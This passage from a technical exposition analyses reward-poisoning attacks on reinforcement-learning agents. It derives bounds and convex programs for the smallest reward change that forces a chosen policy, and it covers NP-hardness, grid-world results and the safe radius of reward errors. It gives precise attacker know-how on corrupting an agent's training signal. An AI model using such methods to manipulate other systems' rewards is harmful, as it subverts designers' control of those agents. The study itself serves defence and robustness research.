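The previous section's comparison of the two gaps showed that, at zero margin, D is at least as large as both Δ, the largest Q* gap, and G, the largest gap in the target's own action values. So this bound is never weaker than either gap bound, and it requires only the state values already needed for the gaps. A change of ½D is always large enough because a change of ½G is.

In the table, the first four columns of numbers use each problem's original starting state.

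| Example | Difference in ρ | Half of it | Occupancy moved | Occupancy bound | D | ½(1 − γ)D | Smallest change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loop | 1 | 0.5 | 2 | 0.5 | 10 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Fork | 0.9 | 0.45 | 2 | 0.45 | 9 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| Rare state | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 5 | 10 | 5 | 5 |
| Fork, right leads back to the start | 0.9 | 0.45 | 2 | 0.45 | 9 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| Fork, two actions in the left state | 0.9 | 0.45 | 2 | 0.45 | 10 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

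In the last row, both gap bounds are below 0.5. The target policy never enters the left state, so its return from the original start is not affected by the mistake it would make there. An agent that starts in the left state loses 1 at every step, which gives D = 10. An attacker who cares only about the states the target policy visits should compute D over those states, which gives D = 9 and a bound of 0.45.

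### When one rival is not enough

The attacker must use a single perturbation to make the target better than every rival, and the change that works best against one rival may help another. Suppose a start state has three actions. Two give a reward of 11, one leading to a left room and the other to a right room. The target action gives a reward of 0 and leads to either room with equal probability. The agent then stays in its room forever and receives no further reward. With γ = 0.9, the target's normalised return is 1.1 lower than each rival's.

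For the rival policy that goes left, occupancy differs by 0.1 for each of the two actions and 0.45 for each of the two rooms, a total of 1.1, so the bound is 1. A change of that size would be enough against this rival alone, but it lowers the reward in the left room and raises it in the right room, which makes going right more attractive. By symmetry, the rival that goes right also gives a bound of 1.

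A randomised policy that chooses left or right with equal probability gives a better comparison. It has the same return as the two rivals and spends as much time in each room as the target does. It differs from the target only in its first action, so the occupancy moved is 0.2 and the bound is 1.1/0.2 = 5.5. A change of 5.5 is also enough, because the attacker can raise the target action's reward to 5.5 and lower the other two to 5.5. The bound from D is only 0.55.

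An optimal target policy must have at least as high a return as every randomised policy, so the occupancy bound also holds when the target is compared with randomised policies. By linear-programming duality, the largest of these lower bounds equals the smallest reward change that makes the target optimal from the given starting distribution.

### Bounds for a set of acceptable policies

Banihashem and colleagues derived bounds from both returns and gaps for a designer who accepts any policy in a given set. Their designer has two concerns. Changing the rewards is costly, and the policy that the agent adopts may earn less under the original rewards. The designer chooses one acceptable policy, makes it optimal, and tries to minimise

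Φ = ‖δ‖₂ + λ[ρ(π*) − ρ(π)],

where π is the chosen policy, both returns use the original rewards, and λ ≥ 0 is the weight on lost performance. With λ = 0 and only one acceptable policy, the smallest Φ is simply the smallest Euclidean change that makes this policy optimal.

Their Theorem 3 uses Δρ, the shortfall of the acceptable policy with the highest return. Let m be the smallest positive share of time that any deterministic policy spends in a state, and let ε be the return margin. For S states and A actions, the smallest Φ satisfies

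(λ + ½(1 − γ))Δρ ≤ Φ ≤ (λ + 1/m)Δρ + (ε/m)√(SA).

Theorem 4 uses gaps instead. For each acceptable policy, take the largest Q* gap among the states it visits, and let Δ_Q be the smallest of these numbers. Then

(λm + ½(1 − γ))Δ_Q ≤ Φ ≤ (λ + √S)Δ_Q + (ε/m)√(SA).

Both upper bounds come from the same change to the rewards. In each state that the chosen policy visits, the designer raises the reward of the policy's action by that action's Q* gap. The policy's actions are then as good as the best ones, and no state's optimal value changes. The designer also lowers the rewards of the other actions in these states to create the margin, which adds the last term. Without the margin, the Euclidean size of the change is the square root of the sum of squared gaps. This is at most √S times the largest gap. It is also at most the sum of the gaps, which is at most the shortfall divided by m.

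The next table applies both theorems to the three examples with λ = 0 and a margin close to zero. The loop starts in A.

| Example | Direct Euclidean bound | Theorem 3 | Theorem 4 | Smallest Euclidean change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loop | 0.82 | 0.05 to 10 | 0.05 to 1.41 | 1 |
| Fork | 0.70 | 0.045 to 9 | 0.45 to 15.6 | 0.70 |
| Rare state | 7.07 | 0.05 to 10 | 5 to 14.1 | 7.07 |

The direct bound for the loop rises to 1, the exact value, if the agent starts in A or B with equal probability. Under each policy, the agent then divides its time equally between two state-action pairs, which reduces the denominator to 1.

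Theorem 3 gives a much weaker lower bound than the direct argument. Its coefficient ½(1 − γ) would suit the ordinary return J, but Δρ is a difference in normalised return and already contains the factor 1 − γ. For normalised return, the direct argument gives a coefficient of ½ under the largest-change norm and 1/√2 under the Euclidean norm. At γ = 0.9, these are 10 and about 14 times the coefficient in Theorem 3.

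The extra factor comes from two steps in the full proof. Banihashem and colleagues first apply Ma and colleagues' lemma to show that the change is at least ½(1 − γ) times the largest Q* gap on visited states. They then use the performance-difference identity to replace this gap with the shortfall, which is no larger. Each step is correct and can hold with equality, but for γ > 0 both can't do so in the same problem, because when the shortfall equals the largest gap, the direct bound requires a change of at least half the gap. Replacing ½(1 − γ) with 1/√2 in the lower bound of Theorem 3 therefore gives a valid, stronger bound and leaves the λ term unchanged.

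Theorems 3 and 4 may also depend on different acceptable policies. Suppose γ = 0 and the common state has two actions, with rewards 1 and 0. The designer accepts two policies. One takes the worse action only in the rare state, so its largest gap is 10 and its shortfall is 0.1. The other takes the worse action only in the common state, so its largest gap is 1 and its shortfall is 0.99. Δρ comes from the first policy and Δ_Q from the second.

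Making the first policy optimal takes a Euclidean change of 7.07, and making the second optimal takes 0.71, so with λ = 0 the designer should choose the second. With λ = 10, the lost performance adds 1 to the first policy's total and 9.9 to the second's. The totals are then 8.07 and 10.61, and the designer should choose the first. Theorem 4 gives the larger lower bound when λ = 0 (0.5, versus 0.05 from Theorem 3), but Theorem 3 gives the larger one when λ = 10 (1.05, versus 0.6 from Theorem 4).

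### Neighbour policies and average reward

Rakhsha and colleagues proved their original bounds for an agent that maximises its undiscounted long-run average reward per step. Here ρ is the average reward, and d(s) is the long-run share of time a policy spends in s. The return bounds above still hold, because ρ is still the sum of occupancy times reward. The gap bounds with the factor ½(1 − γ) become useless, because that factor tends to 0 as γ approaches 1.

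Rakhsha and colleagues need to compare the target policy only with its neighbours. Their proof uses the performance-difference identity twice. If the target's expected return exceeds every neighbour's by at least ε, the identity implies that deviating from the target in any one state has a lower action value than following it. Because every policy visits every state, a second use of the identity then shows that the target is the only optimal policy.

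Take a policy that differs from the target in several states. Its return is lower than the target's, so by the identity it would gain by switching to the target's action in at least one of these states. After the switch, it differs from the target in one fewer state and its return is at least as high. Repeating this until only one difference remains gives a neighbour whose return is no lower than the original policy's. The target's return exceeds this neighbour's by ε, so it exceeds the original policy's by at least ε.

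For each state s and each action a other than the target's, let π_{s,a} be the neighbour that takes a in s, and let d(s) be the share of time this neighbour spends in s. Rakhsha and colleagues define

χ(s, a) = [ρ(π_{s,a}) − ρ(π†) + ε] / d(s),

or zero if this is negative. They also set χ to zero for the target's own actions. Mohammadi and colleagues adapted the measure to their two-agent attack. They compare the learner's target policy with its neighbours while the agent that the attacker controls follows its default policy.

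Dividing the neighbour's advantage in return by d(s) gives its action's advantage under the target's Q values, just as it converted margins in the first section. So at zero margin, χ(s, a) is the target's action-value gap, or zero if the gap is negative, and the largest χ equals G. In the rare state, a return advantage of 0.1 divided by a visit frequency of 0.01 gives 10. In the fork, 0.9/0.1 gives 9. With average reward, a sum of future rewards would usually grow without limit, so the action values here count each reward minus the target's average reward. The differences between actions remain meaningful because the same amount is subtracted at every step.

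Theorem 1 in Rakhsha and colleagues' paper states that for every p-norm with p ≥ 1,

½α max χ ≤ min ‖δ‖ₚ ≤ ‖χ‖ₚ.

The upper bound comes from the attack in the previous section that lowers each rival action's reward, here by χ(s, a). Each reduction lowers the return of the neighbour that takes that action in state s by d(s)χ(s, a), which equals the neighbour's advantage plus the margin. The returns of the target and the other neighbours don't change, because none of them takes that action in that state.

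The lower bound uses α, the smallest overlap between next-state probabilities, in place of 1 − γ. Suppose two agents take different actions in the same state and then both follow the target policy. One can match up their random moves so that at each step they have at least an α chance of arriving in the same state, after which their futures are identical. They therefore spend at most 1/α steps apart on average. If no reward changes by more than x, each of these steps changes the difference between their total rewards by at most 2x. The gap in expected return between two actions can therefore shift by at most 2x/α, so an attacker who must shift it by χ needs x ≥ ½αχ.

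Discounting also gives less weight to each further step apart, so the shift is at most 2x/(1 − γ + γα). At zero margin, this gives the previous section's bound from Rakhsha and colleagues' extended paper, ½(1 − γ + γα)χ.

The occupancy bound is always at least as strong as this one when the rival is a neighbour policy. The occupancy moved is the most that reward changes of size 1 can shift the difference between two policies' returns. For the target and a neighbour, the shift in this difference is d(s) times the shift in the gap between two of the target's action values, so the occupancy moved is at most 2d(s)/(1 − γ + γα). The neighbour's return advantage is d(s)χ. Dividing this advantage by the occupancy moved therefore gives at least ½(1 − γ + γα)χ.

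A chain like the one in Rakhsha and colleagues' experiments shows how large the improvement can be. The transitions are those described in the previous section, with α = 0.1. The four states have rewards of −2.5, 0.5, 0.5 and −0.5 from left to right, whichever action the agent takes. Assume that an agent stays where it is if it tries to move past either end. The target policy always goes right, spends most of its time in the last state and earns an average of −0.435 per step. The neighbouring policy that goes left in the third state spends 35.7% of its time there and earns an average of 0.175 per step.

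The neighbour's advantage is 0.610, so χ = 0.610/0.357 = 1.71, the largest value in this chain. With no margin, Theorem 1 implies that the smallest change needed, measured by its largest entry, is between 0.0855 and 1.71. The occupancies of the neighbour and the target differ by a total of 1.355, so the occupancy bound is 0.610/1.355 = 0.45, more than five times the lower bound from χ.

A change of 0.45 is also enough. In the third and fourth states, the attacker raises the reward for going right by 0.45 and lowers the reward for going left by 0.45. It also lowers the reward for going right in the second state by 0.45. Going left and going right are then equally good in the third and fourth states, and going right is strictly better in the first two.

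## Computing the smallest change exactly

In the examples so far, we found the smallest change by matching a lower bound with an attack worked out by hand. For a larger MDP, standard software can compute the smallest change. Once we fix the transitions and the target policy, the smallest reward change solves a convex optimisation problem, in which any local minimum is also global.

### The optimisation problem

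Ma and colleagues treat the new rewards R′ and the action values Q that go with them as unknowns. The Bellman optimality equation contains a maximum, so it isn't linear. After a successful attack, however, the target's action is the best one in every state, so its value can take the place of the maximum:

Q(s, a) = R′(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) Q(s′, π†(s′)).

This equation is linear in the unknowns, and so is the margin requirement, Q(s, π†(s)) ≥ Q(s, a) + ε for every action a other than π†(s). The attacker minimises the norm of R′ − R subject to these two conditions.

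With S states and A actions, the problem has SA unknown rewards, SA unknown action values, SA equations and S(A − 1) inequalities. For 20 states and two actions, that makes 80 unknowns, 40 equations and 20 inequalities. The inequalities only rule out departing from the target policy in a single state, but this is enough, as with the neighbour policies in the previous section.

The norm determines whether the problem is a linear or a quadratic program. The largest change can be minimised with a linear program that adds one unknown x, requires every reward change to lie between −x and x, and minimises x. Minimising the sum of absolute changes is also a linear program, with one extra unknown for the absolute change in each entry. For the Euclidean norm, minimising the sum of squared changes gives a quadratic program. For a data set, the program multiplies each entry's absolute or squared change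 by the number of records for that entry.

Rakhsha and colleagues write the same kind of problem in terms of returns. Changing the rewards doesn't affect occupancies, so they calculate the occupancies of the target policy and its neighbours in advance. Each neighbour then adds one linear inequality in the new rewards, and action values are no longer needed. In their extended paper, they also let the attacker change the transitions. The occupancies are then unknowns that multiply the unknown rewards, so the problem is no longer convex and is hard to solve in general.

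Banihashem and colleagues adapted the program to a target that needs to be optimal only in the states it visits. In the other states, the best action isn't known beforehand, so no single action's value can replace the maximum. They therefore added an unknown value V(s) for each state. In visited states, V(s) equals the value of the target's action, and elsewhere it must be at least as large as the value of every action. V(s) may exceed the true value of an unvisited state, but the solution is still valid. Reducing V(s) to the true value can only lower the value of departing from the target, and it doesn't change the target's own value because the target never enters those states. At zero margin, the program gives the exact minimum. With a margin in returns, its answer can exceed the minimum by at most the Euclidean norm of the converted action-value margins.

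### The fork and the loop

In the fork, the agent has one choice, so there is one inequality. Going right must be worth at least ε more than going left:

R′(go right) + 9R′(right state) ≥ R′(go left) + 9R′(left state) + ε.

With the original rewards, the left-hand side is 0 and the right-hand side is 9 + ε. Changing all four rewards by x in the helpful direction reduces this difference by 20x, so the largest change to any one reward can be as small as (9 + ε)/20, but no smaller. Under the summed norm, changing a reward that counts nine times requires the smallest total change, so the attacker can cut the left state's reward by (9 + ε)/9 and leave the rest alone.

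The loop has one inequality for each state. Adding them cancels the future values, as it did without a margin, so the four changes must now add up to at least 2 + 2ε, which is 4 when ε = 1. Their Euclidean norm is smallest when each change is 1, which gives a norm of 2. The swap that Ma and colleagues' program returned has this norm. It also satisfies each inequality separately, since moving is then worth 10 and staying is worth 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9.

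Under the summed norm, the swap is one of several solutions. The attacker could also add 2 to both rewards for moving and leave the rewards for staying unchanged, at 1. This has the same summed size of 4 but changes only two entries.

| Example | Largest change, ε = 0 | Largest change, ε = 1 | Euclidean, ε = 0 | Euclidean, ε = 1 | Summed, ε = 0 | Summed, ε = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loop | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
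| Fork | 0.45 | 0.5 | 0.70 | 0.78 | 1 | 1.11 |
| Rare state | 5 | 5.5 | 7.07 | 7.78 | 10 | 11 |

### The cone of rewards that make a policy optimal

A reward table can be treated as a point in a space with one dimension for each state-action pair. At zero margin, the tables that make the target policy optimal form a convex cone, meaning that the set contains every positive multiple of any table in it and the sum of any two. The size of the smallest perturbation is the distance from the original table to this cone, measured in the chosen norm.

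For the loop, we can draw this in two dimensions by giving both states the same rewards, m for moving and k for staying. The cone is the half-plane where m ≥ k. The original rewards are the point (0, 1), and the nearest point in the cone is (0.5, 0.5). As we saw, allowing different rewards in A and B wouldn't allow a smaller change.

A positive margin shifts the cone without changing its shape. If a reward table assigns 0 to the target's actions and −ε to all others, the target's action in each state has a value exactly ε higher than every other action. Subtracting this table from one that meets the margin ε gives a table that meets a margin of zero, and adding it back reverses the step. Requiring a margin of ε is therefore equivalent to adding ε to the reward of every non-target action and then requiring no margin. In the loop with ε = 1, this raises the reward for staying from 1 to 2, so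 the rewards for staying and moving differ by 2 and each must change by 1.

Requiring a margin of ε increases the smallest achievable value of the largest change to any one reward by at most ε/2. This is because an attacker who has already made the target policy optimal can raise the rewards of its actions by ε/2 and lower the others by ε/2. The loop and rare-state examples require the full ε/2. The fork example requires only 0.05 more for a margin of 1, because two of its four rewards repeat at every later step.

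*Inverse Optimization* (Ahuja and Orlin, 2001) studies a more general form of the problem. Ordinary optimisation looks for the best feasible solution under a given cost vector. Inverse optimisation starts with a particular solution and looks for the smallest change to the cost vector that makes it optimal. Interest in such problems grew in the early 1990s from seismology, where researchers wanted to find travel costs that would make given routes through a network the shortest.

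For an MDP, the feasible solutions are the occupancies of all policies, the costs are the rewards with their signs reversed, and the given solution is the target policy's occupancy. Ahuja and Orlin proved that if an optimisation problem can be solved in polynomial time, so can its inverse, whether the change is measured by the sum of the absolute changes or by the largest one. They also allowed each cost to have its own weight, which suits an attacker for whom some rewards are harder to change than others.

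### An exact formula

The previous section derived a lower bound from each rival policy by dividing its advantage in return by the occupancy moved. Suppose that the target has to be optimal only from the given starting distribution, with no margin. If it isn't optimal already, the smallest change is exactly the largest of these lower bounds:

min ‖δ‖∞ = max over π of [ρ(π) − ρ(π†)] / Σ |d†(s, a) − d(s, a)|.

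The maximum covers every policy whose occupancy differs from the target's, including randomised policies.

The proof fixes a limit x and uses a game in which an attacker chooses a perturbation with no entry larger than x and an opponent chooses a rival policy. The opponent's score is the rival policy's lead over the target policy under the changed rewards. If the attacker can choose a perturbation that keeps this score at or below zero for every rival policy, that perturbation makes the target optimal.

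The score is linear in the perturbation and in the rival's occupancy, and the permitted perturbations and the occupancies of all policies each form a closed, bounded and convex set. The minimax theorem, a standard result on two-player games, implies that the best achievable score is therefore the same whichever player chooses first. If the opponent chooses the rival first, the attacker's best response is to add x to the reward wherever the target has the higher occupancy and subtract x wherever the rival does. This reduces the rival's advantage by x times the occupancy moved. The attacker can therefore succeed exactly when no rival's original advantage exceeds x times the occupancy moved, so the smallest such x is the largest ratio of a rival's original advantage to the occupancy moved.

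Randomised policies are necessary because the occupancies of deterministic policies don't form a convex set. In the previous section's two-room example, each of the two deterministic rivals gave a ratio of 1, while an even mixture of them gave the correct answer of 5.5.

Mixing a rival with the target, however, leaves the ratio unchanged, because it reduces the advantage and the occupancy moved in the same proportion. The fork and the rare state each have only one choice to make, so every rival is a mixture of the target and the original optimal policy. All rivals therefore give the ratio found in the previous section, which is 0.45 in the fork and 5 in the rare state.

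In the loop, too, all rivals give the same ratio. Staying postpones later moves, so in both A and B any rival spends no more discounted time moving than the target does. A rival that stays for a fraction f of the time therefore differs from the target by 2f in occupancy, with f more staying and f less moving. Its normalised return is f higher than the target's, so the ratio is 0.5.

The shifted cone extends the formula to a positive action-value margin. Adding ε to every rival action's reward raises a rival policy's normalised return by ε times the share of time it spends on actions the target wouldn't take, and this increase is added to the numerator. With ε = 1, the ratio for always staying in the loop becomes (1 + 1)/2 = 1. Going left in the fork departs from the target a tenth of the time, so its ratio is (0.9 + 0.1)/2 = 0.5. In the rare state, the ratio is (0.1 + 0.01)/0.02 = 5.5. All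 three agree with the table above.

When the target policy must be optimal by a margin, the formula works only if the target visits every state in which the agent has a choice, as it does in these examples. If the target misses such a state, one can apply the formula with a starting distribution that gives every state a positive probability. This gives the smallest change that makes the target optimal by the margin in every state.

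### Attacks on grid worlds

Ma and colleagues tested their program on two grid worlds, in which an agent moves up, down, left or right between cells. In the first, the reward is −1 for entering a white cell, −10 for a grey cell and 2 for the goal. The agent then stays at the goal and receives 0 at every step. The optimal policy takes a route around the grey cells, and the target policy takes a shorter one through two of them. In cells off the shorter route, the target policy uses the same actions as the original optimal policy.

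With a margin of 0.1, the smallest Euclidean change was 2.64, while the Euclidean norm of the original rewards was 21.61. The attack raised rewards along the target route and lowered them along the original one. Changes were larger near the start, although the largest one shown was an increase of 2.139 at the goal.

In the second grid world, each step gives a reward of -1, and two goals give rewards of 1 and 2. Under the optimal policy, the agent goes to the nearer goal, because the extra steps to the farther one lose more reward than the better goal adds. Making the agent go to the farther goal took a change of 0.38, compared with a reward norm of 11.09.

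These changes are about 12% and 3% of the respective reward norms, but these percentages depend on where zero lies on the reward scale. Adding 10 to every reward in the loop doesn't affect which policies are optimal or how large a change the attacker needs. But it raises the norm of the rewards from 1.41 to 21.0, so the same change of 2 falls from 141% of the norm to under 10%. The sizes of the changes are more informative. In the first grid world, an attacker can make the agent accept two penalties of 10 without changing any reward by more than 2.64, because no single change can exceed the Euclidean norm of all the changes together.

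When Ma and colleagues minimised the summed change instead, the attack on the first grid world altered only one reward, raising the reward for "go up" at the goal by 3.27. The agent remains at the goal whichever action it takes, so it can choose "go up" and collect 3.27 at every step forever. Both routes lead to this reward, but if the shorter one saves n steps, the agent collects the reward n extra times, which more than makes up for the two penalties. "Go up" is also the target action at the goal, so the same increase provides the required margin there.

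This change counts only once toward the size of the attack, although the agent collects the extra reward repeatedly. Under the Euclidean norm, the single change would have a size of 3.27, while spreading the attack over many entries reduces the size to 2.64. In the second grid world, the smallest summed change was 1.05, and it altered 12 of the 124 rewards.

### When any permitted policy will do

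The convex program requires a fixed target policy. In Banihashem and colleagues' problem, the designer instead forbids certain actions in certain states and accepts any policy that never takes them in a state it visits. Each acceptable policy has its own cone, and the smallest reward change is the distance to the nearest cone. With two permitted actions in each of 30 states, there can be more than a billion acceptable policies.

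The union of the cones need not be convex. Suppose an agent makes a single choice among two permitted actions and a forbidden one. Rewards of 10 and 0 for the permitted actions and 9 for the forbidden one make a permitted action optimal, and so do rewards of 0, 10 and 9. Averaging the two sets of rewards gives 5, 5 and 9, which makes the forbidden action optimal.

Theorem 1 in Banihashem and colleagues' paper shows how hard the search can be. For any constant p between 0 and 1, it is NP-hard to distinguish problems whose smallest Euclidean change is at most some number ξ from problems where it exceeds

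ξ √((SA)^(1−p)).

No fast method can always find a change within this factor of the minimum unless every problem in NP has a fast algorithm. For p close to 0, the factor is close to √(SA), which is 100 for 10,000 state-action pairs. The result holds for any fixed positive return margin and any fixed discount factor strictly between 0 and 1, even if the designer doesn't care about lost performance.

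The proof starts from exact cover by 3-sets, a problem known to be NP-complete. Given 3k items and a list of triples of these items, the problem is to decide whether some k of the triples contain every item exactly once. Banihashem and colleagues turn each item and each triple into a state. From the start state, the agent moves at random to an item or to one additional state, which we call the checkpoint. At an item, the permitted actions lead to the triples that contain it, and a forbidden action leads elsewhere.

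Under the original rewards, each permitted action falls slightly short of the lead it needs over the forbidden one. Adding 1 to the reward of a triple makes up the shortfall for all three of its items. But at the checkpoint, the forbidden action leads to a random triple, so each bonus also raises the value of that action. The designer can therefore add bonuses of only about k in total before the checkpoint's permitted action loses its required lead.

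If an exact cover exists, the designer gives a bonus of 1 to each of its k triples, and the perturbation has a Euclidean size of √k. If none exists, bonuses within this limit leave some item with too small a bonus, so the designer also has to change other rewards, such as those at the items or the checkpoint. The construction contains many copies of these states, all connected to the same triples. A bonus for a triple applies to every copy, but the designer has to make the other changes separately in each one. With enough copies, the size of the perturbation exceeds √k by the factor in the theorem.

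The task is much easier when actions don't affect the next state. The designer can then treat each state separately and select the permitted action with the highest reward. Suppose that this action has a reward of 1 and two forbidden ones have rewards of 10 and 7. At zero margin, the smallest Euclidean change sets all three rewards to their average, 6, and has a size of √(25 + 16 + 1) ≈ 6.48. The designer would leave any other action with a reward below 6 unchanged. When actions do affect the next state, changing one reward can alter the comparison between actions in many other states, and the proof of Theorem 1 depends on such connections.

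### Searching for a cheap policy

Banihashem and colleagues work with a slightly simpler problem in which the designer picks one acceptable policy and makes it beat every policy that acts differently in a state the chosen policy visits. This simpler problem is still NP-hard in general, and using it raises the cost by at most (ε/m)√(SA), the same margin term as in Theorems 3 and 4. The designer can find the cost of any one policy with the convex program, so the remaining problem is deciding which policies to try.

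One candidate is the policy that minimises the largest Q* gap among the states it visits. This policy is easy to find, unlike the policy that needs the smallest reward change. The algorithm first picks the permitted action with the smallest gap in each state. It records the resulting policy and its largest gap, then removes the state where that gap occurs, all actions that might lead there, and any states left without actions. It repeats these steps until it has removed a possible starting state, then returns the recorded policy whose largest gap is smallest.

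Theorem 4 implies that when lost performance doesn't matter and the margin is close to zero, making this policy optimal requires a reward change at most 2√S/(1 − γ) times the minimum. However, this factor is 200 for 100 states and γ = 0.9.

The paper's main algorithm, Constrain&Optimize, is a local search for a policy that has a high return and needs only a small reward change to become optimal. It starts with the permitted policy that has the highest return under the original rewards and uses the convex program to estimate the smallest change that would make it optimal. It then goes through the states that the policy visits, beginning with those that have the largest Q* gaps. In each state, it tries forbidding the policy's current action, finds the best remaining policy, and calculates the reward change that policy would need. If the new policy has a better balance of return and reward change,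 the search adopts it, keeps the extra restriction and starts again. It stops when no such step helps. The result is never worse than the starting policy, but the search can miss better policies that require several restrictions at once.

Banihashem and colleagues tested the algorithm in three navigation environments, with γ = 0.9 and a return margin of 0.1. The score is the Euclidean size of the reward change minus the policy's normalised return under the original rewards, so lower is better. The last column gives the score for the original optimal policy, which takes forbidden actions in all three environments.

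| Environment | Permitted policy with highest return | Permitted policy with smallest largest gap | Constrain&Optimize | Original optimal policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cliff | 1.59 | 3.93 | 1.59 | 0.27 |
| Action hacking | 14.96 | 5.00 | 3.82 | −2.04 |
| Grass and mud | 9.46 | 17.26 | 7.92 | −9.54 |

In the cliff environment, the agent earns 20 at the goal and loses 1 at every other step, and the designer forbids moves onto the cliff's edge. The search keeps its starting policy, which takes a longer, safe route to the goal. The policy that minimizes the largest gap scores poorly because it never reaches the goal and instead moves back and forth between the start and the state below it.

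The action-hacking environment has goals worth 50, 10 and 5. The designer forbids the action that leads to the goal worth 50, because someone might tamper with that action after deployment. Among the permitted policies, heading for the goal worth 10 earns the most, but the search selects the goal worth 5 because a smaller change to the rewards is enough to make the agent go there. This reduces the score from 14.96 to 3.82.

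In the third environment, the agent earns a reward of 10 for each action it takes on grass, which the designer wants to protect. Under the permitted policy with the highest return, the agent walks around the grass to the goal it originally preferred. The search instead selects a policy that takes the agent to a second goal, which gives a lower return but requires a smaller change to the rewards.

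Banihashem and colleagues also varied the margin and the weight on lost performance, and the search still compared well with the two simpler permitted choices. These comparisons don't show how close the search came to the true minimum. The algorithm needs a table of states and actions, so it doesn't apply directly to agents that represent their values or policies with neural networks.

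## How much reward error leaves the optimal policy in place

The safe radius of a reward table is the most that any entry can be wrong before the policy that is optimal for the written rewards may stop being optimal for the true ones. A designer who suspects errors can calculate it from the written table alone.

### The smallest gap

The bounds for forcing a target policy depend on the largest gap, because the attacker has to close them all. To displace the current policy, closing one gap is enough, so the relevant number is the smallest,

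g_min = min over s and a ≠ π*(s) of [ Q*(s, π*(s)) − Q*(s, a) ].

If no reward is wrong by more than x, the difference between two of the current policy's action values changes by at most 2x/(1 − γ), as in the lower bound from G. When x is less than ½(1 − γ)g_min, every gap stays positive, so the current policy remains the only optimal one.

An error of half the smallest gap, on the other hand, can always create a tie. Lower the reward of the optimal action in every state by g_min/2 and raise every other reward by g_min/2. As in the attack behind the upper bound from G, the changes in future value cancel, so each gap shrinks by exactly g_min and the smallest one closes. Together the two arguments give

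½(1 − γ)g_min ≤ safe radius ≤ ½g_min.

In the loop, the optimal policy always stays, and the gap is 1 in both states. The safe radius is therefore between 0.05 and 0.5, and is in fact 0.05. An error of that size can lower the reward for staying in A to 0.95 and raise the rewards for moving from A to 0.05 and for staying in B to 1.05. Staying in A is then worth 9.5, and moving to B and staying there is worth 0.05 + 9 × 1.05 = 9.5. An error of 0.05 thus makes leaving A as good as staying, but it takes an error of 0.5, ten times as much, to make moving at every step as good as staying.

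The difference can be larger still. In the earlier problem with two rooms, going left and going right are equally good, so the safe radius of either policy is 0, but making the third action optimal takes a change of 5.5. All of this assumes the agent always takes a best action. If its action probabilities vary smoothly with the action values, as under entropy regularisation, even a tiny error can change its policy slightly.

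### The exact safe radius

The current policy stays optimal in every state as long as no neighbour policy overtakes it. For each state s and each action a other than the optimal one, let π_{s,a} be the neighbour that takes a in s, and let d_{s,a} be its occupancy. The occupancy bound is exact for a single rival, so it gives the smallest error that lets this neighbour draw level. The safe radius is the smallest of these errors:

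safe radius = min over s and a of [ρ(π*) − ρ(π_{s,a})] / Σ |d*(s′, a′) − d_{s,a}(s′, a′)|.

A perturbation displaces the optimal policy if it makes even one rival better, so the designer can compute the ratio for each neighbouring policy separately and keep the smallest. With 20 states and two actions per state, this takes 20 divisions. Forcing a target policy required a linear program because the same perturbation had to make the target beat every rival.

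In the loop, starting from A, the neighbouring policy that moves from A has a normalised return 0.1 lower than the policy that always stays. The two policies have no state-action pair in common, so the ratio is 0.1/2 = 0.05. For other norms, only the denominator changes, as it did for the return bounds. The loop's safe radius is 0.07 under the Euclidean norm and 0.1 under the summed norm.

| Example | Smallest gap | Bounds from it | Safe radius | Smallest change that forces the target |
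|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loop | 1 | 0.05 to 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.5 |
| Fork | 9 | 0.45 to 4.5 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| Rare state | 10 | 5 to 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Fork, right leads back to the start | 0.9 | 0.045 to 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| Fork, two actions in the left state | 1 | 0.05 to 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.5 |

The last two columns agree when the agent has only one choice between two actions, because the target is then the only alternative. In general, the action with the smallest gap is not always the first to overtake the optimal one. In the last row, the smallest gap is 1, between the two actions in the left state, and an error of 0.5 closes it. The gap at the start is nine times as large, but an error of 0.45 closes it because errors in the left and right states repeat at every later step.

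The ratio for a neighbour doesn't depend on the starting distribution, as long as the neighbour reaches the state where it deviates. If it never reaches that state, its return and occupancy are the same as the current policy's, and the ratio is 0/0. A starting distribution that gives every state a positive probability avoids this.

If only the agent's behavior from its starting state matters, the formula is still exact when the current policy visits every state in which the agent has a choice. Otherwise, including the unvisited states gives a radius that is safe but may be too small, and leaving them out may give one that is too large.

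Suppose the right state of the fork offers two actions. "Cross" gives a reward of 1 and leads to the left state, while "remain" gives 0.9 and keeps the agent where it is. Going right now has a reward of −0.5. The optimal policy goes left, and would cross if it were in the right state. Checking only the start state gives a ratio of 0.13, which is too high, because an error of 0.07 is enough to make a policy that goes right and remains there equally good. Checking every state gives 0.05, but an error of that size changes only what the agent would do in the right state, which it never reaches. For a designer who cares only about the states the agent reaches, the exact answer is 0.07. Finding it requires comparing the optimal policy with all others, not only those that differ from it in one state.

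### Sensitivity analysis in operations research

Operations researchers have studied the same problem for managers who must estimate the costs in their models. *Optimum Policy Regions for Markov Processes with Discounting* finds the discount factor at which two policies are equally good, for cases where the discount factor is uncertain. For rewards, *A Geometric Traversal Algorithm for Reward-Uncertain MDPs* (2012) uses linear inequalities to define the region in which a policy stays optimal. Standard linear-programming software doesn't give this region, because its sensitivity reports vary the reward of only one state-action pair at a time.

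Such a report can mislead when several rewards are wrong at once. In the loop, moving from A becomes as good as staying if the reward for staying in A falls by 0.1, the reward for staying in B rises by 0.11, or the reward for moving from A rises by 1, with the other two rewards unchanged. If all three rewards change in these directions together, a change of 0.05 in each is enough.

Tan and Hartman (2011), in *Sensitivity Analysis in Markov Decision Processes with Uncertain Reward Parameters*, calculate how far several parameters can be wrong at the same time. Each reward in their model is a constant plus a weighted sum of uncertain parameters, such as the cost of placing an order. They measure errors as a fraction of each estimate. For a single change of action in one state, let c be the value it loses and bᵢ the amount by which this loss changes per unit of relative error in parameter i.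 The policy remains optimal as long as no relative error exceeds

τ = min over s and a of c(s, a) / Σ |bᵢ(s, a)|.

If every entry of the reward table is a separate parameter and we measure errors in absolute terms, τ is the safe radius from the previous subsection. The ratio is again the value lost divided by its sensitivity to error.

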